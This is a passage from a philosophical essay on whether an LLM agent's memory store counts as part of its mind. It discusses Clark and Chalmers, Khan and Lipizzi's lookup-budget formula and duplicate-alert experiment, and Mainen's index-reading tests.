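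*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a system in which the boundary matters even more. One agent acts, while a separate memory agent maintains a bank of entries for it. The bank contains facts about the task, records of what has worked or failed, and a private status field where the memory agent tracks open issues and unresolved risks. The acting agent never sees this field. If we count the pair as one agent, the status field is inside it and may be in constant use. But the part that acts can't use the field directly, so the information in it isn't available for control in general.

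A store can also feed a model's internal layers directly, without giving the model text to read. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes one such system, KBLaM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. KBLaM stores knowledge as pairs of vectors and modifies a pretrained model's attention mechanism to bring them in. The system in *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) compares stored facts with both the question's wording and the model's internal state at the end of the question, so the model doesn't have to write a search. Engineers can add facts to this store without changing the model's weights.

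KBLaM's connection resembles the one between Diva's brain and her silicon circuit, and it meets Chalmers's criterion better than the other two. But Diva's circuit does part of the division, whereas KBLaM's store supplies facts for the model to work on. The difference between direct connection and reading is also smaller for a language model than it is between Diva and Otto, who has to read his notebook. A language model turns all the text in its context into vectors, which its attention mechanism then draws on. An inserted note therefore reaches the later stages of the model in a similar way to a KBLaM entry, although the note has to go through the input first.

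Even a model with a direct connection to its memory leaves most entries unread. *Mixture-of-Memories* retrieves once per question, before the answer begins, so a fact that matches the question poorly presumably contributes little or nothing. *ExplicitLM* (2025) has a memory bank with room for a million short entries, and few questions could require more than a handful. The rest may be directly available, but the model doesn't use them all to answer a question.

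As engineers connect a memory store more directly to a model, the store better meets Chalmers's requirement for consciousness. But under his revised thesis, it counts less as an example of an extended mind, because the connection no longer involves perception or action.

### How many lookups an agent can afford

Khan and Lipizzi propose a different boundary, based on speed. Clark and Chalmers required Otto's information to be constantly there and easy to access, and Khan and Lipizzi interpret these conditions as a limit on how long a lookup may take. They argue that a store is *eligible* to be an agent's working memory if a lookup takes little time compared with a step of reasoning, and that it becomes working memory when the agent consults it in its loop.

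To make this precise, they calculate how many lookups an agent can afford at each step. Let r be the time the model spends reasoning in one step, c the time one lookup takes, and β the largest share of the total time that a designer will allow for memory. With f lookups per step, memory takes f × c and the whole step takes r + f × c. Memory stays within its share as long as f × c is at most β(r + f × c). Rearranging gives the largest affordable number:

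f_max = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Suppose a step of reasoning takes one second and memory may use a tenth of the total time. If the store runs inside the agent's own process and a small local program prepares the query, a lookup takes about 0.117 milliseconds, so the agent can make about 953 per step. If the agent sends its query over a network to be turned into an embedding and then searches a store in the cloud, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds, so the agent can make only 0.36 per step, or roughly one every three steps. Most of that delay comes from the embedding, so an agent that used the fast store but still sent its queries away for embedding could make only 0.55 lookups per step.

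Khan and Lipizzi apply the formula to people too. If a deliberate act takes about a second and recall takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, the formula allows a person roughly 0.6 to 2 recalls per act, which they think fits the limits of human working memory. Otto needs seconds to find a page, so his notebook allows well under one recall per act. They conclude that the notebook is extended *long-term* memory, which agrees with Clark and Chalmers, who presented it as a store of standing beliefs.

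But the formula depends only on a ratio of two times and a designer's choice of β. If we replaced the model with one that took five minutes over each step, the formula would allow the agent more than a hundred lookups in the same cloud store. The store would become eligible as working memory although neither it nor its connection to the agent had changed. Khan and Lipizzi accept that a slow store can be working memory for a slow enough thinker. This makes sense as advice to engineers about how much delay a design can tolerate, but it is less convincing as an account of where a mind ends.

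### What happens when the store is slow

Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether a slower store makes an agent perform worse. They gave an agent 24 security alerts, six in each of four turns. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts. The model had to decide whether to investigate each alert or skip it as a duplicate, and it could see only the last four exchanges. Before any investigation, code called a guard searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident and blocked the new one if it found a match.

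The guard could spend at most 100 milliseconds per turn on lookups. Once it couldn't afford another, the remaining investigations in that turn went ahead unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi ran five sets of alerts on gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini, and changed only the delay they added to each lookup:

| Added delay per lookup | Redundant investigations, of 12 possible |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 |
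| 15 ms | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

At 110 milliseconds, a single lookup exceeds the budget, so the guard never runs and the agent repeats work. The store would have returned the same correct answers at any speed. The models' own ability to recognise duplicates did not change either, and they caught only about five of the twelve.

This is good evidence that delay can change what an agent does when its waiting time is strictly limited, but not that an agent without such a limit needs a fast store. With the 110-millisecond delay and a 500-millisecond budget, gpt-5-nano's redundant investigations fell to 1.6, and a budget that covered every check would presumably have removed them.

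The agent also did fairly well without consulting the store at every step. In another condition, the software had no guard but put the store's contents into the context once, at the start of each turn. The two models then averaged only 0.6 and 0.4 redundant investigations, which was statistically indistinguishable from the results with the fast guard. But this method can't catch a duplicate of something the agent did earlier in the same turn.

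It also matters where the agent ends, because the model never reads the record that blocks an investigation. The guard is ordinary code that compares the proposed action with the store and blocks the action. If the agent is the model, it doesn't access the record, and something outside it prevents its mistakes. If the agent is the whole system, it actively uses the record when it blocks an investigation, but the record controls only that decision. The model can't mention the record or draw any further conclusion from it. So in the experiment where speed has its clearest effect, the model isn't reasoning with what is in its store.

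### When the agent doesn't consult its store

Khan and Lipizzi say that speed is necessary but not sufficient. In their recall experiment, the store answered within a fraction of a millisecond, but the agents searched it only once, so they don't claim that it was working memory. They make that claim only for the guard, where the software ensures that the agent consults the store before it acts. They say the claim is about function, not experience, and they grant that no measurement of speed can prove that a store is part of thinking and not just an aid to it. Readers have to assume functionalism to conclude that the store is part of thinking.

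*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) reaches a similar condition by counting page reads instead of measuring time. Mainen treats the context window as a page that a model can read at each step. If a store has N pages in random order, the model has to read (N + 1)/2 of them on average to find a fact. With an index that divides into b branches at each level, it needs at most about log_b N + 1 reads. In a test with 500 random strings, GPT-4o-mini typically read 21 pages without an index and one with it. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, the model's accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent, so it had been relying on the index.

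The same model did much worse when the pages contained encyclopaedia facts of a kind that was probably in its training data. With 200 facts and a two-level index, it answered 27 per cent of questions correctly, and in at least half the trials it read no pages of facts. It produced answers from its weights, and in 22 of 30 trials it used up its allowance of text. Mainen attributes this to the familiar content, because the model made no mistakes when the pages contained plain numbers.

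Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the model got every answer right with the same 200 facts and a simpler, one-level index. It seems to have skipped the store when the facts were familiar and looking them up took more steps. Mainen repeated only the random-string tests on a newer model, GPT-5.4, so current models may behave better with familiar facts.

Mainen concludes that a model and its store form an extended cognitive system only if the model actually consults the store and treats it as authoritative. This is close to what Clark and Chalmers require of Otto, who rarely acts without his notebook and automatically trusts its contents. The condition has to concern the agent's habits, because if it required the agent to have consulted the particular note, no unread note could be a belief, and Otto would have no belief about the museum until he looked.

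How much a memory store explains about an agent's behavior also doesn't depend on the store's speed. Otto's notebook is slow but explains a great deal about what he does, while a fast store that a model doesn't use explains nothing about what the model does.

### Whether speed can turn availability into access

Even if every lookup were instantaneous, the note about the client's hours would play no part in the email until something requested it or the software inserted it. An agent that made 953 lookups per step would still leave most of a million entries unread. Clark objected to Noë that detail we could fetch gives us only a potential experience. By the same reasoning, an entry the agent could fetch gives it only potential access.

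The bandwidth argument for keeping human experience in the head failed because vision is fast too, so Chalmers relied on directness instead. An agent's memory store can also be fast without being direct. A store in the agent's own process returns results about a thousand times faster than one in the cloud, but if the model has to request a search and read the result, the note goes through the same stages in both cases. A store that fed into the model's layers would be more direct than either, even if it ran on a slow computer.

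Khan and Lipizzi could reply that information can be in working memory without being active. Neuroscientists quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some items in human working memory are inactive until attention reactivates them. Mainen rejects the comparison between context windows and human working memory, which involves kinds of attention and rehearsal that language models lack. Khan and Lipizzi grant that the mechanisms differ and use "working memory" to mean a place in the agent's design. In that sense, a fast store could be part of an agent's working memory even if most of its entries were available but inactive.

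This seems the best way to interpret their claim, and it means that speed matters, but only to a limited extent. When lookups are fast, designers can have the software check the store before every action, so the agent is more likely to find a note when it matters. That makes the unread note more like one of Otto's entries and strengthens the case for calling it a standing belief, but it doesn't make the note an occurrent state. If the software inserted the note before every step and the model used it each time, the agent would be accessing it at every step, but that would be true of a slow store too if the user were willing to wait.
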